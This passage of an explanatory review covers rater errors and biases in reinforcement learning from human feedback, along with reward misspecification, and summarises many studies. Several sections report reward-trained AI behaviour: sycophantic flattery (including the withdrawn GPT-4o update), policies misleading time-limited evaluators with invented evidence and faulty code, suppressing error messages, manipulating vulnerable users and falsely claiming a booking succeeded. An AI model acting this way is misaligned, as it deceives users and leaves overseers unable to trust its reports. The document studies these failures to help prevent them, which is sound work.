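Raters can make random errors, such as pressing the wrong key. They can also be biased, meaning that their judgments differ systematically from the quality they were asked to judge. For example, a rater may keep choosing the longer answer, whatever it says. Collecting more judgments averages out random errors but leaves a bias in place, and the policy learns to produce whatever the bias favours. Over several rounds, raters can also change their standards, and a policy can learn to influence the raters.

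### Random errors

In an invented example, 70% of raters prefer summary A to summary B, and everyone presses the wrong key 10% of the time. The observed share choosing A is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30%, or 66%. A is still ahead, but a team needs roughly 60% more comparisons to be equally sure. If instead nobody presses the wrong key, but B is longer and the raters' liking for length adds 1 to its reward, then in the Bradley–Terry model A's reward lead of 0.85 becomes a deficit of 0.15, and only 46% choose A. Collecting more comparisons would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the bias.

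Ibarz and colleagues measured how much rater errors hurt performance on Atari games by having a simulated rater mislabel a share of its comparisons. They estimated that their human raters made errors 5% to 10% of the time. Errors at that rate did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare.

The damage probably occurs because points are rare, so most pairs show two clips in which nothing was scored. If only 100 of 6,800 comparisons include a scoring clip (again, invented numbers), and raters wrongly pick a winner in 10% of the other 6,700, the reward model is trained on 670 meaningless preferences and about 90 correct ones. The meaningless preferences should cancel out with enough comparisons, but a few hundred are too few.

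For simulated robots, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a set of raters with one weakness each:

- One follows the Bradley–Terry model, so it errs mostly on close pairs.
- One reverses 10% of its answers, however clear the difference.
- One declines to answer if neither clip is good enough.
- One calls a tie if the clips are nearly equal.
- One is short-sighted and gives each step only 0.9 times the weight of the next.

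The short-sighted rater is biased rather than careless. In a clip of 50 steps, the last ten carry about 65% of the weight.

The researchers trained PEBBLE and an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both methods learned well from raters who declined or called ties, but often did badly with raters who gave wrong answers. On the four-legged robot, raters who declined or called ties produced better results than raters who answered every question correctly, which is another reason to let people decline.

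Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which replaces a label of 1 with 0.95 so that the reward model isn't trained toward certainty. The gains were marginal in a test on one task with 500 comparisons. They present this as Christiano and colleagues' correction for careless answers, but that correction caps the loss from any one answer and smoothing doesn't. With smoothed labels, a wrong answer on a pair with a reward gap of 10 still adds about 9.5 to the loss. The test is therefore weak evidence about the original correction.

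Another repair is to estimate how reliable each rater is, one of several that *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback for text generation, lists. In the Bradley–Terry model, this means giving rater i a factor kᵢ:

P(rater i prefers A) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −kᵢ (r(A) − r(B)) ) ).

With a reward gap of 1, a rater with k = 2 picks the better output 88% of the time and one with k = 0.2 only 55%, so the fitted reward depends much less on the second rater's choices. However, a rater with unusual but steady preferences also gets a low k. Repeated questions, described in the previous section, can distinguish such a rater from an inconsistent one.

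### Length

Longer answers often contain more information, so a preference for them isn't always a bias. It becomes one when raters choose the longer of two answers that serve the reader equally well. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced this preference through the loop with 7-billion-parameter Llama models and three sets of comparisons. People made the comparisons in WebGPT, the second set used upvotes on the technical forum Stack Exchange, and software generated the preferences in RLCD.

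| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won by the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between learned reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
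| Win rate over the starting model, length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

To calculate the fourth row, the researchers sorted outputs by length into bands of 20 tokens and compared rewards before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, almost all of the improvement in reward came from longer outputs. Yet the human raters had preferred the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.23. Most of the growth in the preference for length happened when the reward model was fitted to the data, because length is easier to learn than other qualities, so the error comes from the fitted model as much as from the raters.

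For the last row, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula,

reward = 1 − | length / target − 1 |,

which peaks at a chosen target length. Training on it did about as well as training on the learned reward. Language models judged these contests, and they may like length too. But this can't be the whole explanation, because on WebGPT the length-only policy averaged just 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight ordinary answers gave 141 tokens and a win rate of only 48%. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty pushed the policy towards more descriptive text instead of padding.

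No repair worked on all three datasets. Tripling the KL penalty cut WebGPT answers to 120 tokens, but they won only 45% of the time against those from ordinary training. Balancing the data, by discarding comparisons until long and short winners were equally common at each difference in length, had three different outcomes:

- On WebGPT, it removed the correlation with length, but the reward model was then right only 52.6% of the time.
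- On Stack Exchange, it produced a policy that wrote shorter answers than the starting model and won 57% of the time against ordinary training.
- On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62.

Adding comparisons between a good answer and an answer to a different question also weakened the correlation without making the reward model less accurate. The resulting policies won 49%, 58% and 44% of the time. Singhal and colleagues did not test any of these fixes with human judges.

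A team can also write the bias into the fitting formula. If d is how much longer A is than B, the model becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −(r(A) − r(B) + b·d) ) ),

and the policy trains on r alone. The difficulty is that b also absorbs whatever longer answers really add. A cleaner estimate comes from a few hundred test pairs in which someone has padded one answer without adding information. If raters still prefer the padded version, that preference is a bias.

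### Confident tone

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. The researchers instructed language models to answer the same requests either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers, who never saw this instruction, marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers themselves marked a sample of 300 for each kind of error.

The crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They judged that cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers generated without an instruction about tone, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, which left fewer claims to get wrong. The researchers' marks are not a perfect standard, but ordinary carelessness doesn't easily explain why the two groups disagreed about whether the cautious answers had more errors or fewer.

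Asking for a separate accuracy rating won't solve this problem, because these crowdworkers were already judging factual errors separately. Whoever checks the facts needs time and sources.

Assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68. Better answers may also sound more certain, so this doesn't show that tone causes high scores. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained by reinforcement learning on human comparisons, sounded more assertive than another company's model, Command 52B, at the same quality score. The models differ in too many ways for this comparison to settle whether training amplifies the bias, and the researchers call the result preliminary. They also suggest using several raters per answer, but if most raters share the bias, averaging over more of them won't help.

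### Agreement with the rater

A policy is sycophantic when it seeks approval in unwanted ways, such as by endorsing a user's mistake. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause in 15,000 of Anthropic's human comparisons. The raters had written the user's side of these conversations, so a response that agreed with the user usually agreed with the rater.

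The researchers had GPT-4 describe how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the rater's choice from these features. It predicted 71.3% of choices on new pairs correctly, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the strongest, and raters also favored truthful responses.

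The size of a bias in the data is a poor guide to its size in the policy. Even a six-point preference for agreement can have a large effect, because a policy can agree in every conversation. Suppose an agreeing response wins 56% of the time against an otherwise equal one, which is a reward gap of 0.24. If the starting policy agrees 10% of the time and β is 0.1, the best policy under the KL-penalised objective from earlier agrees 55% of the time. If the next round starts from that policy and uses the same reward, the figure is 93%. This calculation assumes that nothing else about the responses changes.

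AI assistants in 2023 were sycophantic. When a user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. But Sharma and colleagues found only partial evidence that the reward model was responsible. As they optimised responses harder against Claude 2's reward model, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

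Before the reward model scored a response, they also gave it a conversation in which the user explicitly asks for the truth. Best-of-n sampling with these scores produced more truthful responses than sampling with the ordinary scores. This method needs no new judgments, but it only works if the reward model can already distinguish true responses from false ones.

More recent measurements suggest that the bias in human comparisons exists but is small on average and uneven. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) rechecked three public datasets, including Anthropic's, with a grader that accounts for whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. The paper cites two 2026 studies by Cheng and colleagues. One found that flattering behaviour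 was slightly more common in preferred than in rejected responses across four datasets. The other found that people can prefer and trust sycophantic advice about their relationships, which gives developers a reason to keep the behaviour.

It makes more sense to collect comparisons in which the user is wrong, and have someone other than that user judge them, than to penalise all agreement with the user. Penalising all agreement would also punish a policy for confirming things that are true.

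### Apparent progress

Ibarz and colleagues told their raters to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but the raters also rewarded behaviour that looked promising. In Montezuma's Revenge, they preferred clips in which the player stayed alive, although the game has no penalty for dying, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they prioritized hitting the ball over scoring, so the policy could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and making an easy hit at the restart.

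Raters also favoured clips in which the player seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, perhaps to encourage exploration. This feedback instead created what the researchers call "reward pits", where the policy repeats the same fruitless behaviour because each repetition still looks like progress.

Giving credit for progress helped Christiano and colleagues' policy in Enduro, and it probably explains why Ibarz and colleagues' human raters did better than simulated ones in BeamRider. It seems to be a mistake when the policy can earn the credit again without finishing anything, for example by repeatedly walking towards a ladder and turning back.

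Ordinary reinforcement learning has a standard solution. If Φ measures how far along the policy is, the extra reward for a step is

γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation),

where γ is the factor by which the learning algorithm discounts later rewards. With γ at 1, walking from Φ = 2 to Φ = 5 earns 3 points and walking back loses 3, so going in circles earns nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding such a reward doesn't change which policy is best. To use this with human feedback, a team would ask raters how close the player is to the goal and reward the change, instead of asking which clip looks better. Ibarz and colleagues didn't try this.

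Their remedy was to start from demonstrations, which show the policy where to explore. With simulated raters, policies made some progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye when they had demonstrations, and none without them. The policies that learned from human raters also had demonstrations, but feedback still misled them in three games. The evidence on the human-trained reward models comes from one run per game.

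### Raters who cannot check what they judge

Some raters could recognise a good answer if they had time to check it, but they don't have that time. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) tested this by giving human evaluators 3 to 10 minutes for each judgment. The tasks were answering questions about long passages and writing programs. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could measure approval and accuracy separately.

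Training raised the evaluators' approval but not the policy's accuracy. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. Without being asked to mislead anyone, the policy had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tend to run. A detector developed on models that researchers had deliberately trained to mislead didn't generalize to this policy.

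*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang and colleagues, 2024) works out why this should happen whenever raters see only part of what a policy does. It assumes that raters form a belief about what happened and compare outputs by the reward they expect under that belief. Ordinary fitting then learns the believed reward, not the true one. For any policy,

average believed reward − average true reward = overestimation − underestimation,

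where overestimation is the average amount by which raters think an output better than it is, and underestimation is the reverse.

Suppose a policy installs software and succeeds 70% of the time, with success worth 10 points and failure 0 (the numbers are invented). Raters see only a log, and they take a log without errors as proof of success. If the policy leaves errors in the log, raters correctly believe its average reward is 7. If it suppresses all error messages, every attempt looks successful and raters believe the average is 10. The true average falls to 6, because users lose useful warnings worth one point. Training on the raters' comparisons therefore teaches the policy to suppress error messages.

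The general result follows from the equation. Suppose the policy with the highest believed reward is not truly the best. Its believed reward is at least as high as the best policy's, and its true reward is lower, so the left side of the equation is larger. It therefore has either more overestimation than the best policy, as in the example, or less underestimation. Lang and colleagues call the second case overjustification, where the policy gives up some real performance to reassure raters who would otherwise doubt it, for instance by spending time on a detailed log that nobody needs.

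A team that knows exactly what raters saw and what they concluded from it can sometimes recover the true reward from their comparisons. In other cases, even with this knowledge, several different rewards explain the comparisons equally well. Teams rarely know what their raters believed, so showing raters more of what they are judging is usually more practical than modelling their beliefs.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an assistant for human fact-checkers. Search results and evidence helped people judge more accurately, but when the assistant also displayed its own verdict, explanation and confidence, people relied on it too much.

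*RLHS* (Kaiqu Liang and colleagues, 2025) instead has raters judge a piece of advice after seeing a language model's simulation of what would follow from it, such as a buyer discovering that a product lacks a feature they wanted. The researchers trained policies on feedback from simulated users, and these policies also did better than ordinarily trained ones when tested with people. The researchers haven't shown that real raters would give better training feedback this way.

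### Standards that move with the policy

MacGlashan and colleagues' virtual dog, from the first section, showed that people judge an action against what they have come to expect. Their method, COACH, reads feedback as an advantage:

feedback = value of the action − average value of what the policy usually does.

Suppose raters score each action by how much better or worse it is than the policy's average, and a good action is worth 10 and a poor one 2 (invented numbers). If the policy takes the good action 25% of the time, its average is 4, so the good action gets +6 and the poor one −2. Once the policy takes the good action 95% of the time, its average is 9.6, and raters give the good action only +0.4 because they now expect it.

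A reward model that pools these ratings can rank actions in the wrong order. For example, a mediocre action worth 6 earns +2 in the first round. If the policy mostly tried that action early and the good one late, the reward model scores the mediocre action higher, and the policy may abandon what it has learned. Comparisons within a round avoid this because the shifting average cancels out, so the good action leads the poor one by 8 points in both rounds.

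Comparisons don't correct for a change in what raters care about. Raters choose the accurate summary when half of the summaries contain errors, but choose by style once all of them are accurate, so the pooled data mixes both criteria. This change isn't a bias if style is what separates good summaries from better ones, but the reward model may become worse at judging accuracy unless the team keeps the older comparisons.

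Lee and colleagues simulated one kind of rising standard. The threshold below which a rater declined to answer, and the gap below which a rater called a tie, both grew in proportion to the policy's average reward. PEBBLE performed well under both conditions, but a rater who declines more often is a milder problem than one who changes their mind about what is good.

A team can measure a shift in ratings by mixing the same outputs into every round. If 50 old summaries average 5.2 in the first round and 4.7 in the fourth, raters have become about half a point stricter, and the team can add that back to the fourth round's ratings. With one independent rating per summary in each round and a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error on the shift is 0.39, so 50 summaries are barely enough to detect a half-point shift.

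Fatigue changes judgments within a session. Tired people take shortcuts, and *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* argues that raters who take shortcuts will rely more on fluency, which is quick to judge, than on facts. Fatigue therefore probably strengthens the biases for length and tone as well as adding random errors. Showing outputs in random order at least prevents raters from always judging one policy's outputs last. Repeating questions at the start and end of a session and comparing the answers shows whether the problem is large enough to need shorter sessions.

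### Policies that change their raters

When a policy is rewarded for a whole conversation, it can increase its reward by influencing how the person judges later responses. It can move the person towards a view or mood in which they approve more easily, so that they give a higher rating at the end. A policy rewarded for each response separately gains nothing from changing how the person will judge the next one.

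*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes training a small Llama model over repeated rounds on feedback from simulated users. The policies learned to encourage harmful habits in users who wanted encouragement, and to claim that a booking had succeeded when it hadn't. When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to such tactics, the policy learned to recognise those users and treated everyone else normally. An average over all users, or a random sample of a few dozen conversations, would easily miss this.

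The researchers tried mixing in ordinary safety training and having another language model veto the worst conversations. Each measure sometimes helped, but sometimes left a policy that manipulated users more subtly. Because the users were simulated, the study shows what the training method rewards but doesn't measure how often real people would be manipulated.

Filtering out manipulation also requires deciding which influence is bad. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) shows that this decision is hard to make. Suppose someone values careful news reports at 5 and gossip at 2, and after a month of reading gossip they value gossip at 8. A policy that fed them gossip did very well by their later tastes. Their original tastes would rule that policy out, but the same standard would also count against a policy that taught someone to enjoy chess.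 The paper compares eight ways of deciding whether to use a person's earlier tastes, later tastes or some combination. Each either rewards influence that people wouldn't want or makes the policy too cautious to be useful.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, several of these problems appeared in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was behaving badly. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

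The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One was the extra reward from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable responses. It also says that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations makes sycophancy worse in some cases.

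The thumbs data is therefore one of several possible causes. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no figures for how much sycophancy rose or how much each change contributed. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. The two accounts are compatible because thumbs data is short-term feedback. A person who gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up may regret following it a month later, but the rating does not reflect that regret.

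The checks before release failed partly because they shared the bias of the reward. OpenAI had given the update to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used it. The users liked it. Other behaviour tests also looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users' response was positive.

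Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let behaviour problems block a release even when user tests look good. It also planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. Neither account reports a test of whether these measures work. Weighting long-term satisfaction addresses the bias most directly, but it is also the slowest measure, because a team has to wait for the outcome before it can use the judgment.

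## Reward misspecification: wrong assumptions about what a judgment means

A learned reward can be wrong even if every rater judges honestly, carefully and by the same standard. The raters' answers may fit several different rewards. The formula that links rewards to answers may be based on a wrong assumption about what the raters were judging. Or the reward model may rely on something that usually accompanies good behaviour without making it good. Removing mistaken labels or separating groups that disagree won't fix these problems.

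### Rewards that fit every answer equally well

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step it takes, and the episode ends when it reaches a goal. A 5-step route earns −5 and a 10-step route earns −10, so the shorter route is better. Now suppose the reward model scores every step 2 points too high. Each step then earns +1, so the 10-step route earns 10 and the 5-step route earns only 5. The robot now earns more the longer it wanders, so the best policy never reaches the goal.

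Comparisons between clips of equal length can't reveal this error. In three-step clips, it adds 6 points to both totals, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between them. A smaller error would do no harm, since adding 0.5 leaves the routes at −2.5 and −5. The error becomes harmful when it gives a positive reward to a step that should have a negative one.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, where a simulated vehicle crosses maps of squares called grid worlds. When episodes could end early, the standard method failed catastrophically unless they corrected for the missing constant. Christiano and colleagues shift rewards to a mean of zero, but this doesn't recover the constant, because it sets the average step's reward to zero regardless of what that reward should be.

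Comparing whole routes of different lengths would distinguish a reward of −1 per step from a reward of +1. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that raters will choose a 5-step route over a 10-step one 99.3% of the time if the reward is −1 per step, and 0.7% of the time if it is +1.

A team can also make every episode the same length. Suppose the robot stays at the goal until step 20 and the correct reward there is 0. The error then makes each step at the goal worth 2 and every other step worth 1. The short route earns 35 and the long one 30, so the short route still leads by 5. Knox and colleagues suspect this is partly why researchers so often force episodes to the same length.

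This problem mostly doesn't affect language models, because the policy writes one response to each prompt, so adding a constant to every score has no effect. In a conversation, however, if every reply received a positive reward, a policy could get more total reward by prolonging the conversation. Knox and colleagues also point out that comparisons of single replies can't show how much later rewards should count relative to immediate ones.

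Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which aspects of the reward various kinds of feedback cannot determine, even with unlimited data and raters who behave exactly as the formula assumes. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward or adding the progress bonus based on Φ from the previous section doesn't change which policy is best.

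| Feedback | What it leaves open | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of clips of any length, with Bradley–Terry errors | Rewards for impossible steps | Yes |
| Comparisons of complete trajectories, with Bradley–Terry errors | Rewards for unreachable steps, and progress bonuses with the same Φ at every starting point | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of clips | The scale of the rewards, and sometimes everything except their order and sign | Not always |
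| Error-free choices between gambles over complete trajectories | The scale, rewards for unreachable steps, and the same progress bonuses | Yes |

The result in the first row depends on comparing clips of different lengths, including a single step against no step. If the clips all have the same length, the comparisons again cannot determine the constant.

The third row means that a reward model can learn less from raters who never make mistakes than from raters who sometimes do. Suppose a risky action wins w points or loses 1 with equal chance, while a safe action earns 0, so the risk is worth taking only if w is above 1. A rater who always picks the better outcome makes the same choices whether w is 0.9 or 1.1, preferring the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss. Raters who err as the Bradley–Terry model predicts choose the safe result over the loss 73% of the time. They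 choose the win over the safe result 71% of the time if w is 0.9 and 75% if it is 1.1, so comparing these percentages shows whether the win outweighs the loss.

In practice, telling 71% from 75% takes several hundred comparisons, and the answer is right only if errors follow the assumed curve exactly. Training on majority labels discards the information altogether. Asking raters to choose between the gamble itself and the safe result would be more direct. R4 (Kharyal and colleagues, 2026) has a similar limitation because it uses only the order of the grades.

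More rounds of equal-length comparisons won't reveal a constant added to the reward at every step, because it cancels out of each comparison. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of feedback narrows the set of possible reward functions more than either kind alone, provided that each rules out some that the other doesn't. They suggest collecting feedback in several environments, because most kinds leave similar ambiguities within a single one.

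A reward that works in one environment can also fail in another, especially if it comes from demonstrations. Suppose an action has two equally likely results, and a demonstrator often takes it. Rewards of 4 and 0 for its results explain this as well as rewards of 2 and 2, because both pairs average 2. If the first result becomes 90% likely in a new environment, the first pair averages 3.6 and the second still averages 2. Skalse and colleagues show that demonstrations can leave the reward almost unconstrained wherever the new environment behaves differently. Comparing a clip of one result with a clip of the other can distinguish the two pairs.

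### Total reward or quality of decisions

The usual formula assumes that raters choose between clips by the total reward inside each one:

P(clip 1 beats clip 2) = σ( Σr₁ − Σr₂ ),

where σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. In the robot example, two steps towards the goal cost 2 points, and so do two steps away from it. The formula predicts an even split, but most people would surely prefer the clip in which the robot approaches the goal.

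Knox and colleagues propose that raters judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour, which they call its *regret*:

regret = V(start) − ( Σr + V(end) ),

P(clip 1 beats clip 2) = σ( regret₂ − regret₁ ).

V is the highest total reward a policy could still earn from a given situation. The formula therefore depends on where a clip starts and ends as well as what happens in between. COACH is similar, but its benchmark is the policy's usual behaviour.

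Another example from Knox and colleagues compares two clips of cars. In one, a car speeds towards a wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, a crash is likely at the start, but the car ends up with only a scrape. The table gives both examples, with invented numbers for the cars.

| Clip | V(start) | Reward in the clip | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot takes two steps towards the goal | −5 | −2 | −3 | 0 |
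| Robot takes two steps away from the goal | −5 | −2 | −7 | 4 |
| Car speeds towards the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Car escapes with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The regret formula predicts that 98% of answers about the robot will favour the clip that approaches the goal. For the cars, the summed-reward formula predicts that 99.3% of answers will favour the car heading for the wall, because the scrape loses 5 points and the crash happens after the clip ends. The regret formula predicts that almost all answers will favour the car that escapes.

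The regret formula also recovers the missing constant. If the true reward were +1 per step, neither robot clip would contain a mistake, because the robot could still wander indefinitely. The formula would then predict that people choose each clip equally often. A clear preference for the clip that approaches the goal therefore rules out that reward.

When actions have uncertain results, Knox and colleagues measure regret by expected results instead of actual ones. Buying a lottery ticket then counts as a bad decision even if the ticket wins. Raters might judge either the decision or the outcome, and the researchers suspect that training and the interface can influence which one they judge.

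The researchers tested the two formulas on people who compared clips of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each square of ordinary road lost 1. They taught participants these values as sums of money and removed those who misunderstood the task, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. Because they knew the true reward, they could check how well each formula predicted the answers.

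The average loss on held-out comparisons was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses roughly correspond to giving the participant's actual answer a probability of 57%, 54% and 50%. Regret predicted the answers better than summed reward did, but neither predicted them well. Part of the remaining loss comes from answers of "same", on which no formula can do better than guessing. When pairs had the same difference in summed reward, participants still tended to favour the clip whose position improved more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3, which is more direct evidence for regret.

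The better description made less difference to the policies. With 181 or more comparisons, both formulas always led to near-optimal routes. With 18 to 91, the regret formula did so more often, although the difference wasn't statistically significant for the smallest sets. However, the researchers had chosen some of the pairs to help the summed-reward formula. Without those pairs, the summed-reward formula produced policies that did worse than moving at random.

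Regret is also harder to compute. V depends on the reward, so an exact method would have to solve the whole task again each time the reward changed. The researchers approximated V by calculating in advance how much of each feature, such as brick road or coins, a range of policies would encounter. A policy's value under a new reward is then a weighted sum of those amounts, and the highest sum is the estimate of V. This worked for a reward with six features, but they did not test it with deep neural networks.

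For language models, the two formulas often give the same prediction. If raters compare two complete responses to the same prompt, both responses start from the same point and nothing follows them, so the difference in regret equals the difference in reward. The choice of formula matters more when responses are unfinished or the conversation continues after the judgment.

More comparisons made up for the wrong formula on the delivery grid, but a team shouldn't rely on that. If raters choose by progress while the formula assumes summed reward, extra rounds may only give a more precise estimate of the wrong reward. The team would do better to copy this experiment's design by teaching raters a task with a known reward, collecting comparisons, and checking which formula predicts them. The alternative is to influence how raters answer so that their choices fit the formula, which *Influencing Humans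 to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* attempted in 2025 with mixed results.

### How much a wrong model of people matters

No formula will describe people perfectly, so it matters how much errors in the model of people affect the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied this for demonstrations, where the learner infers a reward from what a person does.

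In the researchers' worst case, the learner can infer a reward that is far from the truth even though the person behaves almost exactly as it assumes. This can happen when actions vary continuously, such as the force on a lever. The proof changes the person's behaviour only in tiny intervals around the actions in the data. The change is negligible when averaged over all possible actions, but the learner sees only actions from those intervals. The researchers consider this unlikely in practice, because nobody's habits would match a particular dataset so closely.

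Under a further condition, they prove a more useful result:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence.

The error is in the reward function's parameters. The KL divergence measures how far the person's real behaviour is from the assumed behaviour, averaged over the situations the person visits. The constant c measures how sharply the likelihood of an action changes as the parameters change. With c at 1 and a divergence of 0.02, the average squared error is at most 0.04, so the typical error is at most 0.2. Halving the divergence lowers that limit to 0.14, so a better model of people does improve the reward, but each further halving helps less.

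Roughly, the condition is that once a rising reward has made an action less attractive, raising the reward further can't make the action attractive again. The researchers also give a simple navigation problem that violates this condition, though it sounds reasonable. Even when the condition holds, the guarantee covers only the reward, not the policy, because in some environments small errors in the reward lead to large errors in the policy.

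In the researchers' tests, the reward error shrank as the model of the person improved. One test used ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them, then gradually shifted the learner's assumption from near-perfect play to that policy. The learner's estimate of the pad's location became steadily more accurate. This was easier than a real project because the researchers already knew the correct model and could mix in more of it. A team that has to guess how to revise its assumptions could make them worse.

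The usual assumption, that a person usually takes the most valuable action, may also be far from true. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with various planning faults and found that wrongly making this assumption did much more harm than the faults themselves did when the learner knew about them. For example, a person who looks only four steps ahead may walk to a small reward nearby because a larger one is more than four steps away. A learner that assumes normal foresight concludes that the larger reward can't be worth much more.

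Methods that learn from comparisons also fit rewards by maximum likelihood, so Hong and colleagues' argument may extend to these methods, but Hong and colleagues did not test this. More rounds of feedback do not correct a wrong assumption about people. People's responses on tasks with a known reward can correct it, for both comparisons and demonstrations.

### Features that only accompany quality

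A reward model can also predict raters' choices from the wrong features. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this *reward confusion*. It is a kind of causal confusion, in which a model relies on a correlation that holds only in its training data.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied the problem on three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a robot arm touches a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on the person's arm. Software labelled 52,326 pairs of trajectories for each task using the true reward, so the labels contained no human error. The researchers then trained one policy on the reward learned from these labels and another on the true reward.

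| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards also scored the failing policies above the successful ones, by 277 to 124 on Feeding, which shows that the rewards were wrong. The failures alone would not show this, because a policy can also fail under a correct reward. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and policies can learn to run right instead of collecting the coin.

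In Feeding, the true reward falls as the spoon gets further from the mouth in any direction. Almost every training trajectory approached from the front, so the reward model learned to give higher rewards for a smaller signed distance, which is negative behind the mouth. If the spoon is d centimetres in front of the mouth, rewards of −|d| and −d are equal. At 20 centimetres behind the mouth, −|d| gives −20 but −d gives +20, and the robot learned to move the spoon past the person's face.

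In Reacher, fast movement was correlated with slightly higher rewards in the training data, so the policy folded the arm and spun it. The accuracy test missed these faults because its pairs, like the training data, came from trajectories made by adding random actions to a successful policy, which rarely produces a spoon behind the head or a spinning arm.

Increasing the number of comparisons of this kind from 780 to 52,326 raised success from 6% to 60% on Feeding, but only from 4% to 10% on Reacher and from 0% to 1% on Itch Scratching. The largest dataset is less varied than its size suggests, because it consists of all the pairs from just 324 trajectories. A larger reward model matched the true reward more closely on the training data but less closely on the behaviour that the policy eventually produced.

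Removing irrelevant inputs, such as the speed of the arm's joints, greatly improved the Reacher policy. It did little for Feeding, where the reward model misused a relevant input. Penalising the policy for leaving the training data made performance worse.

Sometimes the reward model lacks information that a judgment depends on. In a separate Feeding test, the policy succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model's input included what happened to the food, and 4% when it didn't. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward fed the person 99% of the time without receiving this information. A team should therefore give the reward model everything that raters used in their judgments, even if the policy doesn't need it.

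A reward model may fail to learn what counts as success even when its inputs contain the necessary information. In the Itch Scratching task, the robot must make contact at a new point with limited force, and the reward model never learned to recognise this from positions and forces. Success rose sharply when the researchers added an input that directly recorded whether the robot had scratched.

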